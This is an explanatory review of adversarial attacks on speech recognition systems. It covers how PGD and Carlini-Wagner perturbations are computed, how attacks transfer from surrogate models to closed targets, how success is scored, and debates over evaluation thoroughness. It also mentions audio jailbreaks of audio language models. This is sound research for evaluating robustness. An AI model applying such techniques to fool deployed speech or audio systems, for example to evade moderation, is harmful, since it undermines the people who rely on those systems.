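# How surrogate models and attack tuning change measured attack success on speech systems

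## How attacks on speech systems are built and scored

An adversarial attack on a speech system is a small change to a recording, computed to make the system give a wrong output while a human listener hears more or less the same speech. Researchers measure a system's security by attacking a set of recordings and reporting the share on which the system fails, called the attack success rate. If the system's weights are public, they can compute the change on the system itself. Many deployed systems are closed, so researchers compute the change on a substitute, the surrogate model, and then try the altered audio on the system they want to evaluate, the target model. The attack success rate then depends on the target, the surrogate and how thorough the search for a damaging change was, and a reader cannot tell from the rate alone how much each contributed.

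### What the systems take in and put out

A speech recogniser converts a waveform, a list of numbers called samples, into text. Each second of sound typically has 16,000 samples. Automatic speech recognition is usually abbreviated to ASR, which also stands for attack success rate, so some results tables are easy to misread. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes the classical pipeline. The system cuts the audio into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds, reduces each frame to features modelled on human hearing, uses a neural network to turn the features into probabilities over characters, and decodes those probabilities into words. Newer recognisers combine more of these stages in one trained network, and two designs recur in attack studies. OpenAI's Whisper produces its transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time,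 each depending on the tokens before it. Recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 give one set of probabilities per frame and turn the frames into text using connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which merges repeated characters and then deletes a special blank symbol.

A speaker recognition system takes in the same kind of waveform and makes a decision about the voice. In identification, it picks one person out of a known set. In verification, it compares the voice with an enrolled one and accepts or rejects the claimed identity. Its pipeline is close to that of a speech recogniser but has no decoding stage, because it makes its decision directly from the probabilities over speakers. An attacker therefore has to change only a single decision rather than deal with a whole sentence.

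An audio language model takes in audio, often with written instructions, and returns an answer or an action, such as a call to another program. Older voice assistants split this work between a speech recogniser and a separate language module. In the systems that *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed, the language module processed the recogniser's transcript and triggered the command. An audio language model can answer without producing a transcript, so an evaluator may have no transcript to score and must first decide what counts as a wrong answer.

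### The attack as a search

Training a model means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct output a low probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the audio to raise the loss. Write $x$ for the original recording, $y$ for the correct transcript, $f$ for the model, $\ell$ for the loss and $\delta$ for the change. The attacker looks for

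$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ \ell(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

The condition under the maximum is the perturbation budget, which limits $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the largest change to any single sample, to $\epsilon$. Some studies instead limit $\|\delta\|_2$, which measures the size of the change over the whole recording. The altered audio $x+\delta^*$ is an adversarial example. The formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the system gives any wrong output. A targeted attack must force one chosen output, so the attacker replaces $y$ with that output and minimizes the loss instead of maximizing it.

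Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a large neural network, so every practical attack is an approximate search that may not find the worst change the budget allows. The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from the original recording, or from a random point within the budget, and runs as follows.

1. Feed the current audio to the model, compute the loss, and compute its gradient with respect to the audio. For every sample, the gradient tells the attacker whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply.
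2. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move every sample by a fixed step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget: wherever a sample now lies more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, set it to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of steps.

In symbols, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(f(x_t),\, y))\big),$$

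where $\Pi$ is the projection. Suppose the budget is 45 units on the 16-bit scale of ordinary digital audio, which runs to about 32,000 in each direction, and the step size is 11. A sample that the gradient pushes upward every time sits 44 units above its original value after four steps. The fifth step would take it to 55, and the projection returns it to 45.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the reason for using only the gradient's sign and discarding its size. In a purely linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If no input may move by more than $\epsilon$, the output rises most when every input moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ inputs and an average weight of magnitude $m$, the output rises by $\epsilon m n$. This rise grows with the number of inputs even when $\epsilon$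 is fixed, so negligible changes to each of the 160,000 samples in a ten-second recording at 16 kHz can add up to a large change in the output.

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), is the one-step form of PGD. It computes the gradient once and moves every sample by the whole budget. For a simple linear classifier, that step is exactly the most damaging change. For a deep network, the gradient changes along the way, so one long step can miss what several short ones would find. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for PGD as the general-purpose test and conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better solutions than PGD. Their evidence came from small image classifiers attacked with full access to the weights, which is very different from attacking a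 closed speech system through a substitute.

The Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack arranges the problem differently. It penalises the size of the change where PGD caps it. As Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set it up for images, the attacker minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(f(x+\delta),\, t),$$

where $t$ is the chosen output and the constant $c$ fixes how much a successful attack is worth relative to a quiet one. If $c$ is too small the search rarely succeeds; if it is too large the search succeeds with bigger changes than it needed. They therefore look for the smallest $c$ that works. Two years later Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, carried the idea over to DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser of that period, using the CTC loss and lowering a ceiling on loudness each time the search succeeded.

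PGD at a fixed budget gives the share of recordings on which the attack succeeds within that budget. CW gives the smallest successful change it can find for each recording, so an evaluator has to add a cut-off to get a comparable success rate. Some CW variants also limit the size of the change, so the label "CW" in a results table does not fully identify the procedure used. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, attacked Whisper with a CW variant that has both a penalty and a shrinking cap. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, turned CW into an untargeted attack and projected its result into the same budget as their PGD runs.

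### From the surrogate to the target

PGD and CW both need gradients, and computing gradients requires the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights is in the white-box setting. A black-box attacker has neither the target's weights nor its gradients, but can query the target repeatedly and use its answers to guide the search for an adversarial input, or can use a transfer attack, which has three stages.

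The attacker first crafts the adversarial example on a surrogate, with full access to it. The evaluator makes nearly all the decisions at this stage: which surrogate and loss to use, how many steps to take and of what size, how many restarts to run from different random points, and what budget to set. The attacker then plays the unchanged audio to the target, and the evaluator scores the output. In most of these studies, the attacker passes the file straight to the model, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. The only remaining decision is the success criterion. An example that also fools the target has transferred.

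Recent studies keep the target strictly separate from attack preparation. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of image classifiers, allows no queries to the target while the attack is being prepared. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), the attacker has full access to a public speech recogniser and does not use the target until the audio is finished. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) trains a perturbation generator against one surrogate, then keeps the generator fixed and changes only the transcribing model at test time. Nafez and colleagues study a more closely related pair, in which the surrogate is a public model such as Whisper and the target is a private version that an organisation has fine-tuned, or trained further, on its own data.

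All of these attacks search for inputs that raise the surrogate's loss, but they are scored on the target's output. This assumes that whatever misleads the surrogate also misleads the target, an assumption that can fail even when the search on the surrogate works perfectly.

### What the scores mean

For speech recognisers the basic score is the word error rate (WER). Align the system's transcript with the correct one, count the substituted words $S$, deleted words $D$ and inserted words $I$, and divide by the number of words $N$ in the correct transcript:

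$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

In a hypothetical example, a speaker says ten words, "please send the signed contract to the office before noon". A recogniser makes one error when transcribing the original recording and does rather worse on two attacked versions.

| Audio | Transcript | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | please send the signed contact to the office before noon | 1 substitution | 10% |
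| Attack A | please spend the sign contact to office before noon today | 3 substitutions, 1 deletion, 1 insertion | 50% |
| Attack B | thank you for watching thank you for watching thank you for watching thank you | 10 substitutions, 4 insertions | 140% |

Attack B's WER exceeds 100% because there is no limit on inserted words, so a transcript can be longer than the sentence. Nafez and colleagues found that under attack Whisper tends to fall into repetition loops or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio, and one Whisper model reached a WER of 164.2% on Arabic speech. CTC recognisers can also exceed 100%, mostly by breaking single words into several malformed fragments. An average WER of 100% could therefore mean that every word of every sentence was wrong, or that half the sentences were transcribed correctly and the other half, of equal length, scored 200%.

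An attack success rate counts each transcript as a success or a failure, and for untargeted attacks the result depends heavily on the threshold. If one wrong word is enough, both attacks in the table succeed, but so would the clean recording, whose transcript also contains an error. If an attack must add at least 50 percentage points to the clean WER, B succeeds and A, which adds 40, does not. The same two transcripts therefore give a success rate of 100% under the first rule and 50% under the second. Carlini and Wagner dismiss very loose thresholds in their audio paper, remarking that making a system misspell one word of "test sentence" does little for an adversary.

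Targeted success is defined more precisely. Carlini and Wagner counted a success only when the transcript matched the chosen phrase exactly, with no misspellings or extra characters. Olivier and Raj also required the change to the audio to be quiet enough. Under both rules, the evaluator still chooses the phrase, and its length matters because each extra character required about 0.1 decibels of additional distortion on DeepSpeech. Targeted and untargeted success rates are not comparable, because a gibberish transcript counts as a success only for an untargeted attack.

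In speaker recognition, an attack succeeds if the system names the wrong person, accepts an impostor or rejects the genuine speaker, so word error rate (WER) doesn't apply. For an audio language model, the evaluator has to define which answers or actions count as a success, and different definitions can give different success rates for the same recordings.

Any of these scores needs the size of the change beside it. Most speech studies state it as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, where higher means a quieter change:

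$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

Nafez and colleagues require the speech to be at least 27 dB above the added change. This is an amplitude ratio of $10^{27/20} \approx 22.4$, so the change has on average at most about 1/22 (4.5%) of the amplitude of the speech. Since energy is proportional to the square of amplitude, the change has at most about 1/500 of the energy. To enforce the limit, they let no sample move by more than the recording's average (root-mean-square) amplitude divided by 22.4. A recording whose average amplitude is 1,000 units on the 16-bit scale has a budget of about 45 units, the figure in the PGD example above. At 40 dB, one of the levels that Olivier and Raj used, the ratio is 100 to 1. The 27 dB budget therefore allows a change about four and a half times as large, so a higher error rate at 27 dB does not by itself show which recogniser is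 weaker.

Decibel figures also measure different things. Carlini and Wagner's audio paper reports an average distortion of −31 dB, which compares the loudest sample of the change with the loudest sample of the recording, while SNR compares their average levels. Speech has peaks far above its average level, so if the change is spread evenly over the recording, the SNR of the same audio would be lower than 31 dB.

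SNR also does not measure what people hear, as Chen and colleagues point out. Nafez and colleagues checked their 27 dB audio with automatic measures of intelligibility and quality. Intelligibility was nearly perfect, at 0.97 out of 1, but quality was only fair to good because a faint hiss remained in the pauses between words. The usual budget does not apply to some attacks. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* alters an internal representation of the speech and then resynthesises the audio from it. Resynthesised speech can differ from the original at almost every sample and still sound much like it, so SNR would be a poor guide to how noticeable that attack is.

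### Untuned surrogates and default settings

An untuned surrogate is a public model that the evaluator downloads and attacks without first training it to be more like the target. Other surrogates take more work to build. Abdullah and colleagues describe attackers who query the target and train a surrogate on its answers. Nafez and colleagues, testing their own defence, let the attacker build a surrogate by applying the defender's whole training procedure to a different public speech dataset.

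"Untuned" describes what the evaluator did, not how similar the surrogate and target are. In the main experiment of Nafez and colleagues, the untuned surrogate is the target's direct ancestor. In one test in *Hearing the Unspoken*, the surrogate is a wav2vec 2.0 model and the target is a small Whisper model with a different architecture and training objective. Both surrogates count as untuned, but there is no reason to expect the same attack success rate from them.

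Default settings are the values for the loss, number of steps, step size and other parameters that come with an attack library or an earlier paper. Libraries make an attack very easy to run. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents FGSM as a ready-made function whose main parameter is the budget. Researchers also reuse settings from earlier papers. Olivier and Raj followed earlier work in using one fixed target sentence, and they left Whisper's decoding options at their defaults. Their attack settings and those of the transfer attack by Nafez and colleagues show how much two careful evaluations of similar systems can differ.

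| Choice | Nafez and colleagues, PGD variant | Olivier and Raj, PGD | Olivier and Raj, CW variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | the target's public base model | none (white-box) | none (white-box) |
| Loss | CTC or cross-entropy, to suit the model | cross-entropy | cross-entropy plus a penalty on size |
| Steps | 50 | 200 | up to 2,000 |
| Step size | halved after 10 steps without progress | one tenth of the budget | set by an adaptive optimiser |
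| Budget | SNR of at least 27 dB | SNR of 35 or 40 dB | a cap that shrinks after each success |
| Success criterion | WER | WER | exact target sentence at an SNR above 30 dB |

Computing time is one reason to leave attack settings unchanged. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour on one graphics card to produce a single targeted example. On the faster hardware of 2022, Olivier and Raj needed about 2 minutes per recording for PGD on a mid-sized Whisper model and about 25 minutes for CW. Trying ten combinations of settings takes ten times as long. Olivier and Raj attacked 75 recordings with PGD and 17 with CW, so each recording in the CW test changed the targeted success rate by almost 6 percentage points. In 2026, Nafez and colleagues still gave the amount of computation required as their reason for publishing no error bars.

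Tuning a surrogate also takes time, though not always much. Nafez and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning of a mid-sized Whisper model on about 30 hours of Polish speech takes under two hours on one consumer graphics card, so training time is a weak reason to skip tuning a surrogate when the target is plainly fine-tuned. Training with their defence, which a defence-aware attacker would have to copy, takes about 21 hours.

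Reproducibility is a better argument for using public surrogates with published settings. Anyone can download the same weights, run the same settings and check the number, whereas a surrogate that one team trained privately is hard for others to rebuild. Often the evaluator also has no real alternative, because the owner of a closed system may keep its architecture and training data secret and may limit or forbid the thousands of queries needed to train a lookalike. The evaluator then cannot know what to tune the surrogate towards.

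## Four readings of a low attack success rate

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how secure a closed speech recogniser is. They download a public recogniser, run PGD on it at the library's default settings to alter 100 recordings, and play the altered files to the closed system. An attack counts as a success if it raises the word error rate by at least 50 percentage points. Eight attacks succeed, so the attack success rate is 8%. One researcher might take this as a sign that the closed system resists attack, and another as proof that at least 8% of the recordings are vulnerable. A third would say that the evaluator stopped too early, and a fourth that no real attacker behaves this way.

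### The recogniser resists

Abdullah and colleagues made the fullest case for resistance in their 2020 survey. Adversarial images often fool classifiers other than the one they were crafted on, and many researchers expected the same of audio. Abdullah and colleagues argued that speech systems are too different from image classifiers for that. An image classifier usually works directly on pixels, while the recognisers of that period had the longer pipeline described earlier, built around a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment of the recording to the next. The attacker therefore has to choose the changes at all time steps together, and gradients can vanish or explode on the way back through those steps. The decoder's search for the most likely words has no usable gradient, so the attacker needs a differentiable stand-in for it. An attack that overcomes these obstacles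 often depends on a component that another recogniser lacks. For example, Carlini and Wagner's audio attack exploited DeepSpeech's CTC stage, which had no counterpart in Kaldi, another widely used recogniser.

Their boldest claim was that even a surrogate trained exactly like the target is not similar enough to it. Training on graphics cards introduces small random differences, so two recognisers with the same architecture, data, settings and random seed still learn different decision boundaries, the borders between inputs that produce different outputs. In their experiments, attacks aimed at an unrelated phrase did not transfer even between two such recognisers. An attacker would have to predict the hardware's randomness, which they considered unrealistic. If they are right, tuning the surrogate would help very little, and the low rate reflects how speech recognisers work.

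This claim is narrower than saying the recogniser is secure. Abdullah and colleagues reported that signal-processing attacks, which exploit differences between human hearing and a system's feature extraction, did transfer, and they urged researchers to build defences against those first. They tested only targeted attacks, which are harder than the imagined evaluator's untargeted one, so their result is weaker evidence about the 8%.

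They allowed one exception, which has become more important since. An attack crafted on Kaldi had worked on a commercial system from the Chinese company iFlytek but failed on DeepSpeech. They guessed that iFlytek had fine-tuned the same public Kaldi model, and that fine-tuning moves decision boundaries only slightly. The exception would also cover the fine-tuned models that Nafez and colleagues attacked.

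Chen and colleagues disputed the main conclusion a year later. They reported successful transfer from DeepSpeech to commercial recognisers, and attributed earlier failures to weak traces of the target phrase in the crafted audio. If so, a low rate would reflect a poor attack. Both surveys tested systems that are now old, but the disagreement continues. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) examined models that remove background noise from speech. It found that inaudible attacks generally did not transfer between architectures, and that crafting them on several similar models at once helped only a little. It left open whether more sophisticated transfer methods would do better.

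### At least 8% of the recordings are vulnerable

Anyone can play the eight altered files to the recogniser again and watch it fail. A better attacker working within the same limits could submit those eight files and then look for more, so the best achievable success rate is at least 8%. This holds regardless of why the attack works or what is inside the target. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a theoretical study of attacks on text models, treats every successful attack as unambiguous evidence of vulnerability. It recommends reporting failed attacks with the search procedure that produced them, and not as evidence of robustness.

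A lower bound on attack success measured under a strict perturbation budget can also be informative about attackers who have no such budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that small, bounded changes are a poor match for real threats, but add that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic changes.

Besides being reproducible, the test takes few enough resources to repeat on every new version of the recogniser. Fixed settings also prevent the unfair comparison that would result if an evaluator spent a week tuning the attack on one recogniser and an afternoon on another. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with image classifiers, where each new attack appears to beat its predecessors because researchers use different setups, settings and numbers of calls to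 the model.

Most people who commission a security test want to know whether the system is safe enough, or safer than the alternative. Knowing that it fails at least 8% of the time doesn't answer either question. Suppose the same default attack succeeds 8% of the time on recogniser A and 20% on recogniser B, but a thorough attack would reach 90% on A and 25% on B. The default results would be correct lower bounds, but they would wrongly rank A as safer than B.

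A single pass over fixed recordings also doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed by trying repeatedly. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer testing its own AI model separates the share of individual attempts that succeed from the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeds. In several domains, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could still succeed in most scenarios. *ARENA* (2026) gives an audio-specific reason why repeated attempts can help. Two sound clips with the same caption can register differently with an audio language model, so an attacker who regenerates the clip and tries again may succeed where a fixed benchmark recorded a failure.

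### The evaluator stopped too early

Carlini and colleagues treat robustness as a negative goal, meaning that the evaluator has to show that no attack works. A failed attack is therefore only as informative as the effort that went into it. They call default attack settings "not sufficient" because the people who chose them tested against earlier models. They want every evaluation, whatever its purpose, to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as necessary to find the best attack.

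This adversary also knows how the system works. The assumption comes from cryptography, where Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows its design and only a small, replaceable secret, such as a key, is hidden. Carlini and colleagues also suggest testing whether a search has run long enough by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises. They consider a small number of steps hard to justify, since hardly any plausible attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. For transfer attacks they advise a surrogate as similar to the target as possible, trained on the same data. The imagined evaluator neither used such a surrogate nor checked whether doubling the steps raised the success rate.

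The best argument for such strictness is the record of published defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, using well-known tools. Almost all of the teams that proposed these defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks redesigned with knowledge of the defence. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what the new one required. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy was enough for every defence. One of the thirteen, Temporal Dependency, was designed to detect adversarial audio, and the survey by Abdullah and colleagues had listed it as effective only against attackers unaware of it. According to *Laundering AI Authority with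 Adversarial Examples* (2026), new defences have been proposed and then broken by adaptive attacks for more than a decade.

A low attack success rate also calls for caution when the speech recogniser is undefended, because an attack that is strong against one recogniser may be a weak test of another. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, compared a range of attacks and found that their relative strength varied considerably across architectures.

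This standard is hard to apply to a closed recogniser because Carlini and colleagues wrote for evaluators with full access to the model. With a transfer attack, the doubling test can show that the search on the surrogate has levelled off, but a different surrogate might still produce a much higher rate. Checking each change of settings against the target requires queries, so the evaluation no longer represents an attacker without prior access to the target. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* avoids these queries by tuning on the surrogate alone. Its procedure tries a range of settings on separate recordings, discards those that lower the audio quality too far, and keeps the setting that causes the most errors on the surrogate. This is better than accepting defaults, but it works only as far as errors on the surrogate predict errors on the target.

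There is also no obvious point at which to stop. The teams behind the thirteen defences presumably thought that they had been thorough.

### No real attacker behaves like this

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, object to assuming an infinitely thorough adversary. In their economic view of security, any attack will succeed given enough resources, so a defence is meant to increase the resources required, and a real attacker will take the route that requires the fewest. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then examined web pages that had confused a commercial phishing detector and found evasion tricks that attackers had used for decades.

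Apruzzese and colleagues also think that researchers measure attackers' effort badly. Attack studies usually count queries to the target. In a phishing-evasion contest they analysed, the team that needed the fewest queries submitted its solution last, so the query count did not reflect the time people had spent. Real attackers also face a whole system, with several layers of filtering and perhaps no feedback. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, since those attackers are more common.

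Abdullah and colleagues describe an attacker who gets no feedback from a speech system. This caller knows that someone is transcribing phone calls but has no access to the transcription system and never sees a transcript. The caller therefore cannot tell whether an attack has worked, and the phone line may destroy the small changes to the audio that the attack depends on. Even an 8% success rate could be too high an estimate for this attacker.

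Researchers in other fields have reached similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases and found many in which academics had staged the attack or the attacker had no plausible motive. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks as a useful research tool but impractical against network intrusion detection systems.

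Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove that real attackers avoid gradients. Their case studies concern phishing and spam, and a successful attack on a speech recogniser may leave nothing for a listener to notice. Nafez and colleagues also identify a motive for such attacks, since a garbled transcript can help someone evade content moderation, keyword search or compliance monitoring. An attacker without gradients may also run much the same search less efficiently. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) models such an attacker as someone who tries random changes and keeps the best, whereas a gradient attack calculates which changes to try.

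An 8% success rate is not always reassuring, even when the attacker has a limited budget, because the number of attempts matters as much as the rate. If every attempt had an independent 8% chance, an attacker with 20 attempts would have a $1 - 0.92^{20}$, or about 81%, chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, since attempts on the same recording are unlikely to be independent.

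Some recent work tries to measure effort directly. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, plot the success of attacks on language models against the computation spent. In their example, one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt and another on the tenth, but attacks on both have a success rate of 100% when ten attempts are allowed. They also agree that weak attacks which ignore a defence overstate robustness. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) takes effort into account when testing attacks meant to make audio language models answer requests they should refuse, and finds large differences between models.

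### The questions that divide them

To test how much the surrogate matters, an evaluator could hold the attack settings fixed and replace the downloaded surrogate with models progressively closer to the target. If the rate stayed near 8% even with a near copy, the result would strongly support Abdullah and colleagues. If it rose steeply, the original 8% would mostly reflect the difference between the downloaded surrogate and the target. The target's owner could also run a white-box attack. If that succeeded on nearly every recording while transfer attacks kept failing, the recogniser would be vulnerable but hard to attack through a surrogate, which is what Abdullah and colleagues believed about the systems of their time.

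The effect of the settings calls for the reverse experiment, with one surrogate and many attack configurations. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models, proposes two measures for this purpose. The variant sensitivity measure is

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best rate} - \text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}},$$

and union coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one configuration succeeds. If three configurations reach 8%, 8% and 32%, the mean is 16% and the VSM is 0.5, so a report of the default result alone would badly understate the attack. If all three reach 8%, the VSM is zero, but union coverage could be anywhere from 8%, if they break the same recordings, to 24%, if they break different ones. Low values on both measures would suggest that the default attack was adequate for that surrogate. High values would favour Carlini and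 colleagues.

A lower bound on attack success supports some conclusions but not others. One successful attack is enough to show that a weakness exists. To test whether lower bounds are also good enough for comparisons, an evaluator could rank a set of recognisers twice, once under the default attack and once after tuning the attack carefully against each. If the order held, results from the default attack would be a reasonable basis for choosing between products. The variation that Olivier and Raj found between architectures is a reason to doubt that the order would always hold. A claim that a recogniser is safe needs evidence about attacks that the evaluator did not run, which a lower bound cannot provide.

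Experiments cannot fully settle which attacker to assume, because the answer depends partly on the evaluation's purpose. Carlini and colleagues accept that stopping a particular adversary and finding a system's worst-case behaviour call for different methods. They would limit what the attacker knows and how far the audio may change, but not how hard the attacker tries. Apruzzese and colleagues would limit effort too. Incident records from deployed voice systems would help, as would the prices of other attacks, such as replaying a recorded voice or adding loud noise. If these achieve the same goal for less money, the success rate of a gradient attack has little bearing on the immediate risk. Crafted audio recovered from a real fraud would be strong evidence that the rate is relevant to that risk.

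## How the surrogate changes results for speech recognisers

Until about 2022, researchers who crafted a targeted attack on one speech recogniser and tested it on another almost always measured a success rate near zero, so the choice of surrogate seemed not to matter. Later studies measured effects ranging from none to near-total loss of the transcript. Much of this variation comes from how closely the surrogate was related to the target.

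### Early recognisers

The early evidence came from DeepSpeech models. Olivier and Raj recount that targeted attacks failed to transfer between DeepSpeech2 models that differed only in their random training seed. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which more than 17,000 adversarial examples crafted on one DeepSpeech model failed on nine others.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, tried to find out which part of a recogniser limits transfer. With a full-size system, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they removed, so they built a tiny recogniser with about 250,000 parameters and a vocabulary of nine spoken digits. They trained five copies with the same data, settings and seed, and on each copy crafted attacks that turned every digit into each of the others. A second copy produced the same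 wrong digit 42% of the time. They then changed one component at a time, retraining five copies and repeating the test after each change.

| Change to the digit recogniser | Targeted transfer rate |
|---|---|
| None (control) | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits, flattened into one long vector, in place of speech | 19% |
| Learned layers in place of hand-designed audio features (MFCCs) | 60% |
| A convolutional layer in place of the recurrent network | 88% |
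| One label for the whole recording in place of a character for each frame | 99% |
| 30 possible words in place of 9 | 19% |
| Four digits per recording in place of one | 4% |

The measured 4% in the last row is close to what we would expect if each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, since all four would then transfer $0.42^4$, or about 3%, of the time. On the same assumption, a fifteen-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts. Sound itself does not seem to be the obstacle to transfer. Ordinary image classifiers of similar size showed 100% transfer in the same study, but images passed through the speech pipeline transferred less often than speech did.

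Abdullah and colleagues concluded that existing gradient attacks were unlikely to achieve targeted transfer against real recognisers, because an accurate recogniser needs most of the components that hinder transfer. The percentages from the digit recogniser don't carry over to larger systems. Removing the recurrent network doubled transfer in the digit recogniser, but when they trained full-size recognisers without one, no attack transferred. They also measured only targeted success, so attacks that failed in their tests may still have badly garbled the transcripts.

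One kind of attack from this period did transfer. The attack in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) uses no gradients. It breaks a recording into components and removes more and more of them until a model mistranscribes what is left. Audio made on models that were harder to fool transferred better, as expected, since a harder model forces the attacker to remove more of the signal. Better surrogates therefore also led to larger changes to the audio, and a comparison of surrogates that doesn't fix the perturbation budget mixes the two effects. When Olivier and Raj controlled the size of the change, this attack had little effect at any SNR above 20 dB.

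### Recognisers with self-supervised pretraining

Recognisers such as wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT first learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech, typically by predicting parts of the signal hidden during training. Developers then fine-tune them on transcribed speech. The first stage, called self-supervised pretraining, changed the results on attack transfer.

Olivier and Raj ran untargeted PGD between selected pairs of models at an SNR of 25 dB. They attacked two of the targets with two surrogates each, so only the surrogate changes for those targets.

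| Target (clean WER) | Surrogate | WER under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent encoder–decoder (5.0%) | The target's own encoder, with CTC decoding | 121% |
| Recurrent encoder–decoder (5.0%) | An unrelated Transformer encoder | 14.1% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 960 hours (3.5%) | The same pretrained model, fine-tuned on 100 hours | 84.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, fine-tuned on 960 hours (3.5%) | wav2vec 2.0 Large | 37.5% |

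The first target would have seemed fairly robust to an evaluator who chose the Transformer as the surrogate, but defenceless to one who chose the target's own encoder.

Targeted attacks, by contrast, had almost no transfer even with the shared encoder, but they partly succeeded between the two fine-tuned versions of wav2vec 2.0 Base. The surrogate did not have to be a speech recogniser. Olivier and Raj attacked the pretrained wav2vec 2.0 Base model before it was trained to transcribe, by pushing its internal representation of the altered audio away from that of the original. At 20 dB, this raised the WER of its two fine-tuned versions to 82% and 96%. The WER of wav2vec 2.0 Large, which was not derived from it, stayed at about 10%.

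Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) followed this up on a larger scale in *Watch What You Pretrain For*. Their results overturned the prediction of the digit-recogniser study, which Abdullah had led. They crafted targeted attacks on 85 short recordings, using wav2vec 2.0 Large and HuBERT Large together as surrogates, and tested them on twelve other public recognisers at an average SNR of 30 dB. They scored targeted success as one minus the WER measured against the attacker's chosen sentence, so a transcript with half the chosen words gets half credit. This is far more lenient than the exact match that Carlini and Wagner required.

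On six targets whose pretraining data resembled the surrogates', targeted success was between 50% and 81%. It was about 20% on two targets pretrained on other data, and 6% to 8% on the four without self-supervised pretraining. The WER of those last four under attack, capped at 100%, was still between 63% and 91%, so an evaluator who counted any serious transcription error as a success would have reported a high success rate on them, rather than the almost zero rate found by counting the attacker's words.

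To test whether pretraining was the cause, Olivier and colleagues trained two wav2vec 2.0 models from scratch on transcribed speech alone. They measured attack success by the percentage of matching characters, which is already 15% to 20% for two unrelated sentences. Attacks between the two unpretrained models scored 19% and 23%, close to that baseline, while attacks from well-trained pretrained models on other pretrained models scored between 25% and 47%. The unpretrained models were less accurate, which might have explained the difference, so the test included a pretrained model with a similar clean error rate, fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech. Surrogates with different pretrained weights still reached about 43% on it.

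Attack success also varies widely between pretrained surrogates. With wav2vec 2.0 Large as the target and the attack settings held fixed, HuBERT Large gave a character-level success rate of 71.8%, a smaller wav2vec 2.0 model gave 29.2%, and Data2Vec Base gave 13.7%. All three were public models fine-tuned on the same 960 hours of speech, and an evaluator could have downloaded any of them and reported the result as an attack with an untuned surrogate.

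### A public model and its fine-tuned descendants

The models in those studies date from 2022 or earlier. The most extensive recent evidence comes from Nafez and colleagues, who attacked fine-tuned versions of four public models: two Whisper models, a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 and MMS, which covers more than 1,000 languages. They fine-tuned each model separately on about 30 hours of Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, which gave twelve targets, and attacked each one using the public model it came from as the surrogate. The attack was untargeted, at 27 dB, and made no queries to the target.

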